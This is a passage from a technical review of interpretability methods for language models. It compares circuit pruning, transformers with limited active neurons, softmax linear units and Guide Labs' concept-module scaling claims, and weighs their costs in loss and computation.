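Drori acknowledges that the objection applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. It applies most directly to Drori's own version of the method, which set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average because zeros usually gave smaller circuits. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes, but it might have been more faithful. The difference in size surprised one commenter on the post, who had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits.

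Still, Gao and colleagues' check, which ablates only the circuit, cannot fully answer the objection. It shows that the nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the complete network. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which replacing the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from other inputs must not change the result. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted new mistakes by the complete model.

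Another commenter suggested a tougher test. After the researcher chooses which nodes to keep, an optimizer searches for the combination of other nodes whose removal raises the loss most. A circuit that works only because some particular combination of nodes is missing would fail this test.

### Adding neurons and limiting how many are active

The most direct way to get one feature per neuron is to add neurons. Jermyn and colleagues did this in toy models in 2022. The larger models had more neurons that respond to a single feature, but they required more computation.

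Adding neurons was not enough to make a small language model interpretable. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained 35 five-layer transformers on children's stories, with 256 to 16,384 neurons in each feedforward block. In most of these models, each block kept only the values of its 8, 16, 32 or 64 most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero.

To score a neuron, a language model wrote a description of it based on the passages that activated it most. The model then used the description to guess which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

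| Neurons per block | Limit on active neurons | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | none | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Multiplying the number of neurons by 32 raised the score by only 0.10. Limiting activity then added another 0.20. The model with the limit had about the same pretraining loss as the dense model with 1,024 neurons, so the improvement required eight times as many neurons without reducing accuracy.

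Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models, where M is the number of neurons per block divided by 256 and K is the number that can be active:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

At a fixed width, reducing K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, an increase of about 3%. Making up for this requires 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as many neurons. The formula should not be extended far beyond these models because, unlike the one Liu and colleagues fitted, it has no constant term and so implies that the loss would fall to zero with enough neurons. When K was 8, 23% of the neurons in the widest model were almost never active.

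Korznikov and colleagues also found compact circuits. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability, and removing them reduced it to a fifth. But the researchers chose these neurons for a single prompt and set all others to zero, so Drori's objection applies here too.

In a further experiment, a dense block of 1,024 neurons learned to imitate one of the sparse blocks of 8,192, with a normalized squared error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse block's neurons. One dense neuron combined neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. The dense block was nearly as accurate with far fewer neurons, but those neurons were hard to interpret.

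### Softmax linear units

A gentler way to discourage sharing is to change the activation function. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues introduced the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share of an exponential total:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

Four neurons with inputs 4, 1, 1 and 1 have outputs of about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the strongest neuron keeps most of its value. If all four inputs are 1, each output is only 0.25. A feature spread over many neurons therefore becomes weaker than one with its own neuron.

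Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that SoLU increases the share of neurons that respond to a single concept without making the language model worse. Korznikov and colleagues are less convinced, because weakening activations can hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them, as Elhage and colleagues had themselves acknowledged. For example, the four outputs of 0.25 still contain all the original information, and multiplying them by 4 restores it. A fixed limit on active neurons avoids this because it sets the other outputs to exactly zero.

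Ordinary neurons may also be less of a problem than these methods assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in language models are as sparse when described in terms of feedforward neurons as when described in terms of sparse autoencoder features. If so, special training has less to offer over careful analysis of an existing model.

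### Guide Labs' scaling laws

Guide Labs, a company that trains interpretable language models, says in its post *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) that these models become more interpretable as they grow. They have a concept module between an ordinary transformer and the output. The module splits the final activation vector into three parts: one for more than 33,000 human-labeled concepts, one for concepts that the model discovers, and one for the remainder.

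Guide Labs measured how accurately the module detects labeled concepts, how separate the labeled and discovered parts are, how much of each prediction passes through concepts, and how well a concept's effect on the output matches its label. All four improved with more compute. Detection and separation depended mostly on the number of parameters, while the match with labels depended mostly on the amount of training data. Formulas fitted to smaller models predicted three of the four measurements well for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the fourth was better than predicted.

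These are the developer's own results, and they measure a different kind of interpretability than circuit size does. Training directly rewards the module for detecting concepts and keeping its parts separate, so we would expect a larger model to do both better. The measurements do not show whether anyone can follow the calculations inside the transformer that feeds the module. The post also compares Guide Labs' models only with one another, so we can't tell from it how much the module reduces accuracy.

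### Equal width, equal parameters or equal computing

Weight-sparse transformers look cheap or extremely expensive depending on which dense model we compare them with:

| What is equal | Result for the weight-sparse model |
|---|---|
| Width and total parameters | Higher loss, smaller circuits |
| Nonzero parameters | Probably lower loss and smaller circuits, with a wider network |
| Pretraining loss | Circuits about 16 times smaller, for 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
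| Computing | Much higher loss |

The second row assumes that widening a model with a fixed number of nonzero weights helps across the whole range, starting from a small dense model. The last row follows from the third because the dense model could be made much larger or trained for longer with the same compute.

The transformers with a limit on active neurons show the same pattern on a smaller scale. At equal width, the limit raises the loss. The sparse model with 8,192 neurons per block has the same loss as the dense model with 1,024, but each of its blocks needs about four times as many multiplications per token, even if the hardware skips every zero. Only eight neurons per block are active for each token, but the network has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest. With a residual stream of 256 coordinates, this takes about 2.1 million multiplications, and writing the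 eight results back takes about 2,000 more. The dense block needs about 0.5 million in total.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that larger models could avoid much of this extra computation, because networks of specialized experts already grow wider without a proportional increase in computation. Those networks choose a few experts first and never calculate the activations of the rest. To get the same saving, an interpretable model would have to predict which neurons will be active without computing them all, which the models in this experiment did not do.
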